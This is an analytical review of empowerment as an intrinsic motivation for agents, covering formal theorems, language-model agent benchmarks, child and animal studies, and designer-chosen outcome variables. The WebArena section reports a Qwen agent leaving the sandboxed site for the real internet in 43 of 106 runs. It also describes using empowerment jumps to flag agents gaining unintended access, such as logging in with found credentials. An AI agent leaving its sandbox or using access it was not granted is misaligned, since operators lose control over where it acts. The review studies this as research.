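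The state with more empowerment is also not necessarily the better place to wait for a goal. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, the agent can always reach either of two targets. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets but hits the intended one only 23 times in 30. The first two rows of the table follow from their probabilities, and the third is a variation.

| Starting state | Empowerment | Average reward, variance equal to number of targets | Average reward, variance 1 |
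|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, always hits | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three targets, hits 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three targets, hits 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

With the paper's scaling, the agent gets more reward from the three-target state, although its empowerment there is little more than half that in the two-target state. Part of this advantage comes from the scaling, which makes rewards more variable when there are more targets. If the variance is the same everywhere, the two-target state gives slightly more reward. But if the agent's aim improves from 77% to 80%, the three-target state gives more again, so the conclusion holds without the paper's scaling.

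The two measures disagree because they treat failure differently. A few misses destroy a large share of the information, as with the agent that lost almost half its empowerment to a 10% failure rate, but they reduce the expected reward only in proportion to how often they happen. An agent that expects to be rewarded for hitting the best of several targets should accept some misses in exchange for a third target, but an agent that maximizes empowerment would not.

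### Unlimited bits from tiny movements

In Theorem 4.3, every state has an independent reward, so two neighbouring states can differ in value as much as two distant ones. In a physical world, neighbouring states are usually closer in value than distant ones. For example, a cup that is useful on the left side of the table is about as useful a millimetre further left.

Ji and colleagues show how much this matters with a simple construction (Propositions G.1 and G.2). From a starting state, the agent has K skills, each of which takes it in one step to its own target, where it stays. Observing a target identifies the skill exactly. The observation is uninformative only if the run stops before the agent leaves the starting state, which happens with probability 1 − γ. The information is therefore γ log₂ K bits, which grows without limit as K grows and is infinite for a continuous range of targets.

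If we now put all the targets inside a ball of radius ε, the information doesn't change, because the targets are still distinct. But suppose the reward changes by at most one point per unit of distance. Two targets in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. With a million skills, a γ of 0.99 and a one-millimetre radius, the agent has 19.7 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one point per metre, choosing the best skill instead of the worst gains the agent at most 0.002 points.

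This is an extreme version of the case in which a robot earned its reward for two skills by raising its arm to 9 cm and 10 cm. Suppose a robot can move its hand along a line 10 cm long, and its sensor distinguishes positions a millimetre apart. The hand has about 100 distinguishable positions, which gives 6.6 bits of empowerment. With a sensor a thousand times finer, the hand has 100,000 distinguishable positions and 16.6 bits, although the robot can reach no further and do nothing new.

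Real sensors and motors are noisy, so the empowerment score never becomes infinite in practice. Researchers have long known that empowerment can diverge when computed in continuous worlds, so they limit it by assuming some noise or a limit on power. The assumed noise then determines which differences count. If a designer sets it at a centimetre, the agent ignores differences of a millimetre, which is sensible for carrying cups but wrong for threading needles. The formula can't be used to choose the right setting, because that depends on how smoothly the reward varies, and the formula doesn't include a reward.

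### When some goals are likelier than others

The guarantee also weakens if rewards vary more at some states than at others. Proposition H.1 multiplies the guarantee by the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where the reward varies least. If even one state is irrelevant to every goal, that standard deviation is zero and the guarantee vanishes. The agent might still do well, because the guarantee is only a lower bound.

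It can also do as badly as the guarantee allows. In Proposition H.2, Ji and colleagues reuse the agent with K separate targets, this time in a world with countable states. They choose a distribution of rewards that varies only in ways the agent's choice of target can't affect. For instance, all the targets might share one reward that is high in one draw and low in the next. With 1,024 targets and a γ of 0.99, the agent has 9.9 bits of control over where it goes, but every skill earns the same reward, so J is zero. The total variance of the rewards can be arbitrarily large, so the result doesn't come from making all rewards small.

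This construction is contrived, because nothing the agent could have learned would have helped it. A case with a useful alternative is more troubling. Suppose that, for the first two states in the table, rewards vary only at the three targets and the other two are always worth zero. An agent that maximises empowerment still goes to the two-target state, where it has 1 bit of empowerment and earns nothing. In the other state, with 0.57 bits, it would have earned 0.95 on average.

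Treating all states alike depends on how someone has divided the world into states, so it isn't a neutral choice, even for an agent with no knowledge of its goals. The ten grains of sand in the earlier example count as 1,024 states, and the isotropic distribution gives each its own independent reward. This makes every arrangement of the sand as likely to matter as a meal or a broken arm. Under this assumption, an agent would even be right to prefer state B, with its twelve injuries, to state C, because an injury would be as likely as anything else to earn the highest reward.

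Ji and colleagues scale the variance so that splitting a state in two doesn't change the distribution of the agent's returns. This works when every skill divides its time between the two halves in the same proportions, as happens when the halves differ only in something the agent can't influence. It doesn't help with sand, because the agent can choose how the sand is arranged.

Assuming an isotropic reward therefore means assuming that everything is equally relevant. Empowerment is a reasonable guide when this is roughly true. For example, an agent in a maze whose next destination could be any cell should wait somewhere well connected. Alexander Turner and colleagues, cited by Ji and colleagues, use the same kind of assumption to show that optimal agents tend to prefer actions that leave many future options. But the assumption is false for almost anything a person would ask a robot to do.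 In those cases the theorem doesn't guarantee that empowerment will help, and how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

### Empowerment and performance in language-model agents

The largest recent set of data comes from programs that use a language model to act in text-based environments. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked whether agents with more empowerment also perform better on average across many tasks. If so, evaluators could compare agents without writing a new benchmark for every setting. Song and colleagues justify the idea with a reward bound by Myers and colleagues, which again assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states.

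The EELMA method estimates effective empowerment, the control that agents actually exert. For each step, it estimates how much information the agent's action carries about the agent's state a random number of steps later. This is hard with text because the same situation can be described in many different words, so EELMA first uses an embedding model to convert pages and actions into short lists of numbers. It then trains networks to pick the true future state out of a batch that also contains futures from other runs. One version of this task gives the networks only the current state, and the other also gives them the action. The estimate is how much the action improves their performance.

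In every experiment, the agents worked on assigned tasks, with goals that varied from run to run. An agent that can reach whatever goal it receives will steer towards many different states as a by-product, so control and success should correlate somewhat. The study can therefore show that empowerment reflects capability, but it doesn't directly test the hypothesis of Salge and colleagues, because no agent in it was trying to maximise empowerment.

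#### Games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games small enough to check its estimates by counting. One was a grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's typical error was 0.06 bits on the grid and 0.16 bits in the puzzle. When another model rephrased the observations in varied language, direct counting became much less accurate (errors of 0.30 and 0.44 bits), while EELMA's reported errors stayed low. The evidence for the puzzle is mixed, however, because an appendix gives a mean estimate of only 0.025 bits from rephrased text, compared with a true value of about 0.295.

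Changes that made the agents worse at the games also lowered their empowerment. Removing the instructions to reason step by step before acting lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. In the puzzle, empowerment was about 0.3 bits when the agent had no memory of earlier steps, compared with 0.4 when it remembered the last three. The goal in these games was a random position or a random arrangement of disks, so the assumption that all states are equally likely to matter was close to true.

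#### Websites and customer service

Song and colleagues ran a harder test on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out realistic tasks on copies of websites. They tested four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B) on four sites and compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing a task in fewer steps. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three sites (GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop), but the two measures were hardly related at all on the shop's public pages. The table gives results for three of the models on two of the sites.

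| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit | o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 0.070 | 0.50 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 13% | 0.066 | 0.69 bits |
| Shop | o3 | 15% | 0.059 | 0.55 bits |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only four models and depends on how performance is defined. On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks of the three models in the table and had the least empowerment, but it also took more steps, so it scored below GPT-4o on discounted reward. Ranking the models on that site by tasks completed, regardless of speed, would therefore give a different order from ranking them by empowerment. All four models are also well behind current ones, and the three in the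 table completed at most about 17% of their tasks on any site, so the pattern may not hold for stronger agents.

Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.39. If the two were unrelated, 16 independent points would still have a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. Simpler measures correlated less with reward; the entropy of the states an agent visited, for example, had a correlation of 0.16. Control over outcomes therefore seems more informative than variety, although neither predicts performance well across different sites.

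Agents with more empowerment did not always perform better. On the shop's public pages, many tasks asked for facts such as the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues suggest that agents failed these tasks because they reasoned badly about the numbers, so more control over the browser didn't help. On Reddit, Qwen performed poorly but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the copy of the site and gone onto the internet, mostly to the real Reddit. These outside pages were new, distinguishable states that its actions controlled, but they were useless for its tasks.

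τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, produced a similar failure in its retail tasks. In the airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 had 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits of empowerment, and the larger models also earned more reward. In the retail tasks, where all three passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment. They invented many different invalid commands, and each command produced its own error message. Because the messages depended reliably on the actions, they counted as control. The overall correlation for τ-bench was 0.71, but it comes from only six points, three from the airline tasks, where empowerment clearly rose with reward, and three from the retail tasks, where it clearly did not.

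Song and colleagues also found a case where extra control was useful for nearly every goal. They switched off the automatic login for the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) Logging in earned no reward, but the agent had to log in to reach the tasks on that site, much as an agent needed the key to reach the closed areas of the grid. Song and colleagues propose using such jumps in the score to detect agents that gain more access than their operators intended. An evaluator would still need to know which access was permitted, because a password raises the score whether or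 not the agent is allowed to use it.

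## How do animals and people limit the kinds of control they seek?

Kittens and toddlers learn many skills without anyone writing a reward function for them, and they don't pursue every new way of getting hurt. Something seems to narrow their search for control. If designers could identify it and copy it, an artificial agent might prefer useful abilities to useless ones without anyone having to state its goals.

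### Survival as a source of relevance

Guckelsberger and Salge look for the answer in the need to stay alive. They start from Froese and Ziemke's 2009 criticism of robotics, which was that a designer usually decides which results count as good or bad for a robot, so those results matter to the designer and not to the robot. Froese and Ziemke called their alternative "enactive" AI, after a school of cognitive science that studies how living things make sense of their surroundings by acting in them. They took the idea that an organism's existence is precarious from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Unlike a stone, which can do nothing and still exist, an animal soon dies if it stops feeding and protecting itself. Food and shelter therefore matter to the animal, whatever an observer thinks.

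To meet its needs, an animal has to affect the world and sense the result. Guckelsberger and Salge infer that the body of an animal that can no longer do this will eventually fall apart, which is why they treat zero empowerment as the limit of survival. An agent that stays above zero is also preserving its ability to stay above zero, which is close to how the biologists Maturana and Varela defined a living system. (The horizon has to be long enough, since a sleeping animal has almost no control over the next few seconds.)

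An agent also needs to notice when it is drifting towards the limit. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind, which should keep away from the edge because a gust is more likely to blow it off there. Suppose the agent can stay where it is or step in four directions, and looks one step ahead. In the middle it has five possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. At the edge, one of the steps takes it off the bridge. If a gust also blows it off one time in five, whatever it does, its empowerment there is only 1.65 bits.

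On a calm day, however, the edge also scores 2.32 bits, because falling off is a distinguishable fifth outcome. As with the disabling injuries, the agent needs a longer horizon to detect how much control it would lose by falling.

Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that empowerment overcomes one part of the frame problem, the difficulty of acting appropriately within a given context, because it makes future states relevant to the agent's continued existence. But they concede that maximising empowerment doesn't make that existence precarious. Most robots don't have to feed or repair themselves, so switching one off for a week does it little harm. A designer or an environment has to put the agent's existence at risk before survival can determine what is relevant to it.

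Even for an animal, the goal of survival leaves many choices open. Thorns that scratch an animal without reducing its options, like the painful injuries in state B, bring it no closer to death, so an agent that only keeps its empowerment above zero has no reason to avoid them.

A state with more bits of empowerment isn't necessarily safer. At a horizon of one step, the windy edge of the bridge has more empowerment than a sheltered dead end, which has 1 bit because the agent can only stay or leave. The enactive argument therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid death, but the injury problem concerns outcomes short of death, which the argument doesn't rank.

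Animals rank outcomes using hunger, pain and body temperature. Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that an organism might maintain its empowerment by regulating several specific variables such as these, without ever calculating empowerment itself. That is plausible, but it would mean that pain, rather than a general measure of control, keeps the animal out of thorns.

### Would a newborn know what to practise?

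Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the brain and AI, have debated at length how much specific drives limit the kinds of control that animals and people seek. Cannell holds that a general drive for empowerment, together with curiosity, explains most of what animals and people want. He thinks the values that depart from empowerment are almost all related to sex. Byrnes thinks evolution also built in many separate drives, and he counts raising children and helping relatives as further exceptions.

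In Cannell's account, for example, a desire for social status can grow out of a desire for control, without a gene for status. An infant first learns to control its limbs. It then discovers that what its parents believe and want has huge effects on its surroundings, so it tries to control that too. The same learning signal applies to the position of an arm and the opinion of a parent, because both are hidden variables that affect what happens next.

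Byrnes objects that a newborn can't work out what will give it control. Even an adult can only judge this with some idea of where they are going, because the answer depends on what happens later. A set of lock picks might be useful to someone spending the day in a city, but it would be extra weight on a remote mountain, and in other situations it could get its owner arrested if the police found it.

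A baby knows much less about its future. Byrnes points out that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. Flapping will eventually give a bat control, but this can explain the newborn's flapping only if the newborn has some way of finding that out. Byrnes concludes that each species evolved an urge to practise the skills its ancestors needed, so a newborn doesn't have to work out what will be useful. He admits that he hadn't checked whether young bats practise flapping when raised away from other bats.

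Cannell replies that this expects too much of the drive. An animal estimates its control from what it currently knows, and for a newborn that means moving its head, making sounds and controlling its limbs. The same drive produces different behaviour in different bodies, so a bat flaps its long arms, which are built for flapping, while a human baby flails its short ones. Simulated agents that maximise their options learn to balance, run and walk without being told which skill suits their body. Cannell adds that a bat may also be born with wiring that predisposes it to flap, and that the general drive then improves this behaviour.

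These replies answer part of the objection. An animal's body limits what it can control, and the animal can find out what its arms do without foreseeing flight. But wiring that biases an animal towards flapping is inherited knowledge about which skills will matter, so Cannell's last reply concedes part of Byrnes's point. Byrnes also notes that a general drive could be enough to teach walking without being the whole explanation of how animals learn it. Newborn humans make stepping movements long before they can walk, and an animal rewarded for a few movements known to suit its body should learn faster than one with only the general drive.

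Cannell and Byrnes disagree in a similar way about play-fighting, which makes young animals better fighters years later. Cannell describes a dog and a cat in his home. The cat had learned that being caught meant being pinned to the floor with no options, so it ran to places it could escape from. Byrnes accepts that this explains how the cat plays, but asks why it starts a game when it could lie on the couch. Animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight. Cannell grants that some of the skill is instinctive, and that holding back from real bites needs a more specific explanation.

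Cannell and Byrnes both rely mostly on examples, and Byrnes jokes that they may only be arguing about whether empowerment explains more than 0% or less than 100%. In Cannell's account, animals' bodies and some inherited wiring limit their options, while in Byrnes's account a longer list of drives does so. The two accounts differ less than they seem to on the problem of useless and harmful control, because in both, evolution has supplied information about what mattered to earlier generations.

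Another participant in the exchange would refuse a hundred new ways to be tortured (similar to the hackathon paper's million ways to suffer) but would be tempted by a hundred new pleasures. Pain and pleasure can explain this difference, but a drive that counts options can't.

### Having an effect, having a skill and wanting to use it

Psychologists who study motivation have a related problem with the word "competence". Self-determination theory, one of the field's most influential accounts, treats competence as a basic human need. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) point out that the theory uses the word in at least four senses, and they match each sense to formulas from reinforcement learning.

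- Effectance is noticing that our actions cause something, even by accident. One matching formula rewards an agent for changing features of the world that it can influence, divided by the square root of the number of times it has been in the resulting state. The same effect is worth half as much on the fourth visit as on the first.
- Skill use is noticing a chance to exercise an ability, or noticing that we are exercising it. The reward used in skill discovery belongs here.
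- Task performance is doing well at something we intended to do. The matching agents choose a goal and earn more reward the closer they get to it.
- Capacity growth is noticing that our skills are getting better or more numerous.

Empowerment has no term for whether an agent wants to use the control it has. It fully counts a stunt performer's ability to crash a bicycle at will, even though the performer doesn't want to crash on the way to work. An ordinary cyclist doesn't want to either, and if one crashes by accident, empowerment does not include that effect on the world unless the cyclist could repeat it deliberately. Of the four meanings, only task performance requires an intention, and even then the formula takes the goal as given. In one of the systems that Lintunen and colleagues describe, the agent picks its goals at random from a learned range of situations like those it has seen,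 so an unpleasant situation can become a goal as easily as a pleasant one.

People might also limit their search by seeking growth in their capacities. Some agents choose goals by learning progress, the rate at which their success is changing. They neglect skills they have already mastered and those still too hard to improve. A child with this motive would tire of a rattle after mastering it. Such an agent wouldn't spend its life perfecting one useless pose, but it could still master twelve ways of causing injury, one after another.

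An early system by Barto, Singh and Chentanez added a new skill whenever the agent observed a "salient" event. The programmers specified which events were salient, such as a light turning on or a bell ringing, and left the question of what makes an event salient for later work. This approach would solve the problem if the agent could tell which events deserved a skill.

### Control as a way of learning causes

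Children might narrow their search by learning what causes what. In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, the developmental psychologist Gopnik (2024) argues that an agent with a more accurate causal model necessarily has more empowerment, and that gaining empowerment makes the model more accurate. She uses an "interventionist" view of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. An agent that seeks a strong link between its actions and their outcomes is looking for causal relations in this sense.

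Learning what causes something doesn't always give a person more control over it. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the moon and the tides. If someone could move the moon, the tides would change, so the moon causes the tides. But nobody can move it, so a child who learns this gains no control over the sea. Causal knowledge is more likely to bring control when it concerns things within reach, such as a stick that can pull a toy nearer.

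An agent that looks for relations it can control will at least ignore noise. Agents rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because each new frame is a surprise. The static doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so it adds no empowerment. A child can therefore use causal learning to find out what it can control, but not which kinds of control are useful.

In experiments from the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it. In similar studies, babies moved a mobile or switched on lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow, and continued even when they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when the effect depended on them, but not when it happened by itself. In 2023, Sloan and colleagues found that babies alternated between kicking and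 lying still. The pauses reduced the time the mobile spent moving, but they were a good way to test whether kicking moved it.

Yiu and colleagues take these results as evidence that control itself is rewarding. If so, the results are also evidence that infants don't seek only useful control, since making a mobile swing doesn't get a baby food or warmth.

Older children also learn from what other people do. In one experiment, two-year-olds saw a toy car hit a block, which made a light go on. If a hand had pushed the car, they could turn on the light themselves. If the car had moved on its own, they looked towards the light in anticipation but didn't try to turn it on. Watching people might usefully narrow children's search for control, because adults rarely demonstrate pointless actions, but the experiment didn't test this.

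### Choosing between star machines

Yiu and colleagues tested more directly whether people care about control. In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn stars into other stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. The adjustable machine produced a star that matched the size of the slot. The fixed machine produced the same size whichever slot the narrator used. The random machine produced all three sizes with no pattern.

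Yiu and colleagues call the fixed machine "controllable" because its output is reliable. But by the formula for empowerment, choosing a slot on the fixed or random machine gives no control over size. Only the adjustable machine gives such control, at log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

The participants then had to make new things. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults chose the right slot on the adjustable machine (chance was 33%). When asked for hats of different sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Chance ranged from 8% to 42%, depending on the size of the hat and of the fixed machine's stars. Many also transferred the pattern from size to brightness, as 48% of children and 69% of adults made a dim light bulb (chance was 17%).

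Finally, participants chose a machine to keep, either for work (making new things) or for play. The paper omits some of the percentages below, but they can be calculated from its test statistics. It reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for work, which the test statistics show must be a misprint for 6.67%.

| Machine | Control over size | Work: children | Work: adults | Play: children | Play: adults |
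|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 1.58 bits | 49% | 75% | 31% | 59% |
| Fixed | 0 bits | 31% | 18% | 34% | 21% |
| Random | 0 bits | 20% | 7% | 35% | 20% |

Adults preferred the adjustable machine for both work and play. Children preferred it for work, but their choices for play were no different from chance. This result fits poorly with the idea that children seek empowerment in free exploration, because play was the only case in which nobody told them what to make. The other tasks show that people can recognise and use control when they have a goal. Children may have found the random machine more fun because it surprised them.

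The second study, with 66 other children and 60 adults, comes closer to separating relevant from irrelevant control. The slot determined the star's size in one machine and its brightness in the other, while the remaining property was random. Both machines give 1.58 bits of empowerment, so empowerment is no basis for preferring either. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

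People can therefore pick the kind of control that suits a purpose and ignore a conspicuous feature that varies at random. But the experimenters supplied the purpose, so neither study tested how people choose between useful and useless control without a stated goal, and none of the machines could do any harm.

### Exploring without instructions

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) gave people more freedom. They let 24 adults and 51 children play Crafter, the survival game mentioned earlier, for up to 20 minutes. Players watched a short video explaining the buttons but received no goal and saw no score. The analysis included only 26 of the children, all at least eight years old. For comparison, Lidayan and colleagues trained some artificial agents to seek either novelty or a variety of states, and others to stay alive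 and unlock the game's achievements, such as gathering materials and making tools.

The researchers measured how varied each player's states were, how much new information the player gathered and how much empowerment they experienced. Players with more varied states and more empowerment unlocked more achievements. The paper plots these correlations but doesn't state their size. Information gain didn't show the same relationship, perhaps because a player can gather information by trying every button everywhere, even where most buttons do nothing. Variety rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, so empowerment may be a better guide once a player has seen most of what the game contains.

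Some of this correlation comes from how they measured empowerment. They added up the empowerment of every state, using only the results the player had observed and treating untried actions as having random results. Players who try more things in more situations will tend to get a higher total and will probably unlock more achievements too, so the correlation doesn't show that players were seeking control. Many also knew what to look for, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, a similar game.

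The study also cannot separate useful control from useless control, because Crafter offers little useless control. Its achievements cover all the meaningful changes a player can make. A player who gains control over the game's contents will therefore almost certainly make progress, whereas an agent in a world full of sand could learn to control the sand without making any.

Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough while playing for their speech to be analysed, those who voiced goals more often, such as getting meat or mining stone, also unlocked more achievements per game (ρ = 0.8, p = 0.005). Asking questions had no such relationship with success. This is only a lead for further research on the role of goals, because the analysis was exploratory and covered so few children. Children who were already playing well might also have found more goals to talk about. Having a goal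 doesn't guarantee a sensible choice of outcome either, since one player's stated aim was to find out what happened when they died.

Such experiments make the player start the game again with nothing, but the measure of empowerment hardly registers injury. Lidayan and colleagues defined a state by what the player was facing, what the player was carrying and any *increase* in health, food, water or energy. They left out decreases, so a player who found several reliable ways to get hurt would earn no empowerment for the injuries themselves. The researchers, rather than the players, therefore excluded injuries, and they did so before play began. They chose this definition to capture what players were likely to notice and control, and they warn that the results are sensitive to it.

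## Can a designer solve the problem by choosing which outcomes count?

In the study of people playing Crafter, the researchers kept injuries out of their measure by deciding in advance which changes counted as outcomes. A designer can do the same for an artificial agent. If nobody wants the agent to practise lowering its own health, the designer can leave health out of the outcomes that count towards its empowerment.

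Choosing which outcomes count is the simplest remedy for useless and harmful control. It hardly changes the formula, because empowerment has always depended on what the agent's sensors detect, as it did on the grid where Klyubin and colleagues placed a box. Recent definitions keep this dependence. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi reports on a talk in which Abel, of Google DeepMind, defined empowerment as the influence of an agent's actions on its own later observations. Abel's example was a violinist playing with a pianist and a guitarist. Her empowerment is how much her notes influence what the other two play. If she could hear only the piano, her influence on the guitarist wouldn't count.

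### Scoring an agent on part of what it sees

Taking away sensors would narrow the outcomes, but it would also blind the agent. A robot that can't sense its own legs will have trouble walking to a ball, even if the ball is all that matters. So designers let the agent see everything and compute its score from part of what it sees. If g is a function that picks the chosen variables out of the full state, the score of a state is

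$$\mathcal{E}_g(s) = \max_{\pi} \, I^{\pi}(Z; g(S_{+}) \mid s)$$

The skills π can still respond to the full state, and only the outcome is narrower. Dropping a variable merges outcomes that differ only in that variable. Some states lose more empowerment from this than others, which can change which states the agent seeks.

Choosing a variable doesn't specify which of its values are good. According to Hadi, Abel's framework contains no goals. In discussion, Abel suggested treating reward as a special part of the observation, but he doubted that this would capture whether an agent's influence serves a goal. Empowerment has the same difficulty, even if the designer counts only the agent's own reward as an outcome. An agent that can choose between a high and a low reward has one bit of empowerment, while an agent that always gets the high reward has none.

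### Two policies and a classifier

The largest test of this remedy is *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where Ji and colleagues call their method SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains the two policies described earlier, one that seeks states with high potential empowerment and one that runs skills from them. Training repeats these steps:

1. The first policy controls the agent for 100 steps. Wherever the agent ends up is the starting state for a skill.
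2. The program draws a skill at random, and the second policy follows it for the rest of the episode (300 steps in the physical simulations and up to 900 in Crafter).
3. A classifier looks at a starting state and a state some random number of steps later, and learns to pick out the skill that ran from a large batch of alternatives.
4. The second policy earns more reward the more clearly the classifier can identify its skill.
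5. The program averages the expected reward of eight random skills to estimate the empowerment of a state. This estimate is the first policy's reward.

The designer's choice takes effect at step 3, where the classifier receives only the chosen variables. Both policies still receive all the variables. If the classifier receives only a ball's position, an unusual pose earns a skill no reward unless it helps move the ball.

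Switching between the two policies within an episode also matters. When Ji and colleagues trained them in separate episodes from the same starting state, the agent still learned skills there, but the policy meant to seek empowerment no longer did so reliably, presumably because it had poor estimates for places where the agent had never practised a skill.

### The inventory in Crafter

In Crafter, the agent observes 1,345 numbers and has 17 actions, such as moving, collecting, crafting and fighting. Ji and colleagues gave the classifier only the 12 numbers that describe the agent's inventory. They left out health so that the agent wouldn't learn to lower it.

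Without any reward from the game, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier result cited for an agent exploring without rewards is about 5.5. In one episode, the first policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, the agent used different skills to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, build a furnace or defeat an enemy.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the choice of variables contributed. Most of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting a material, making a tool or placing something built from materials, and all of these change the inventory. So by choosing the inventory, the designers chose variables close to those the game scores. They also didn't run the agent with all the variables, so nobody knows whether it would have learned to lower its health. Another weakness of the comparison with 5.5 is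 that SEE used almost one extra simulated step for every step counted in its reported training budget.

More empowerment didn't always mean more achievements either. When Ji and colleagues left out the term that makes the skills' reward a valid estimate of information, the agent unlocked more than nine achievements, but its score no longer estimated empowerment. Another variant unlocked many achievements even though its estimated empowerment collapsed.

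The agent did learn to look after its health to some extent, although health didn't count. It dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, since a dead agent can no longer change its inventory. So a designer can leave out a variable and still have the agent protect it, as long as losing it would reduce the agent's control over something that does count. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it didn't learn the more complex crafting.

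The most striking behaviour is harder to interpret. Early in training, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house for defence against enemies. But placing a plant or a table uses up materials, which makes the skill easier to identify from the inventory. The agent may have learned to do this for the shelter, for the change in inventory, or for both, and pictures of the finished walls don't show which.

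### An ant, a ball and three cubes

A cleaner comparison uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in a walled arena with a ball. Ji and colleagues trained it twice with the same method. In the first run, the classifier received all 42 variables, including the joint angles and the positions of the robot and the ball. In the second, it received only the ball's two coordinates.

When all 42 variables counted as the outcome, the first policy walked to the central region of the arena and stayed there, and the skills then took the robot outwards in different directions. The robot could produce plenty of distinguishable outcomes this way without touching the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the first policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. The designer had not written a reward for approaching or kicking the ball.

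However, the two runs differed in more than which variables counted. When only the ball counted, it started at the centre of the arena and the robot started most of the way to the centre, so walking to the ball was at first almost the same as walking to the centre. The clearest difference between the runs is that the skills moved the robot's body in one and the ball in the other.

An experiment with a robot gripper helps to rule out the simpler explanation that these agents head for the middle. Three cubes lay in a corner of the play area, far from where the gripper started, and only the cubes' positions counted as outcomes. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed there, using different skills to knock them in different directions.

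Even with the right variables, an agent needs a good estimate of its empowerment. Ji and colleagues tested two earlier methods, Mohamed and Rezende's and the later LatentGCE, on the same tasks with the same chosen variables. Neither method reliably led the agent to find the ball. When the agent using LatentGCE did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where there are fewer ways to move it. Because no complete public version of these methods existed, Ji and colleagues wrote much of the code themselves, so the failures may partly reflect their implementations.

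### High scores for tiny movements

Empowerment can grow without limit in a continuous world if tiny differences count, and several variants of SEE ran into a practical form of this problem. Ji and colleagues therefore judged their agents by the score and also by how close the robot got to the centre, the ball or the cubes, and how far its skills moved things.

One variant trained the classifier only on pairs made up of a skill's starting state and a state it later reached. This is closest to the definition of empowerment, which always refers to a particular starting state. The standard version for physical simulations also uses pairs from the middle of a run, which gives the classifier more varied examples. With all 42 variables, the stricter variant learned to recognise skills from small disturbances. Its scores were high, but the policy meant to seek empowerment hardly moved.

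The same variant learned sensible behaviour when only the ball or the cubes counted. This is some of the best evidence for choosing which variables count, because narrowing the outcomes removed many of the small differences that the classifier had exploited.

Even when only the ball counts, how much the skills move it depends on the classifier used to recognise them. The standard classifier converts the starting state and the later state into short lists of numbers, subtracts one from the other, and checks whether the difference points in the direction assigned to the skill. It can recognise a skill only if the skill produces a consistent change of this kind. Ji and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible classifier that could use any pattern in the two states. With only the ball counted, the skills learned this way barely moved it. Over the whole of training, the ball reached 280 of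 the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard classifier.

With all 42 variables, the flexible classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment than the standard one, but the robot explored less and its skills took it less far. A designer who compared only the estimates would have picked the worse agent. The estimates come from different objectives, so we can't tell from them whether the flexible classifier really increased the robot's empowerment, or by how much.

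In the physical simulations, SEE also adds random noise to the classifier's input, as described earlier, with noise five times larger for the ant than for the cubes. So after choosing the ball, a designer still has to decide how far it must move before the movement counts.

### Control over a chosen object

*Object Empowerment*, Rasheed's doctoral thesis (2026), counts only the state of one object as an outcome. Object empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to that object's later state. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can leave the object in. As in SEE, the agent sees the whole world, but its score depends only on the chosen outcomes. If the object can't move or change, the score is zero everywhere.

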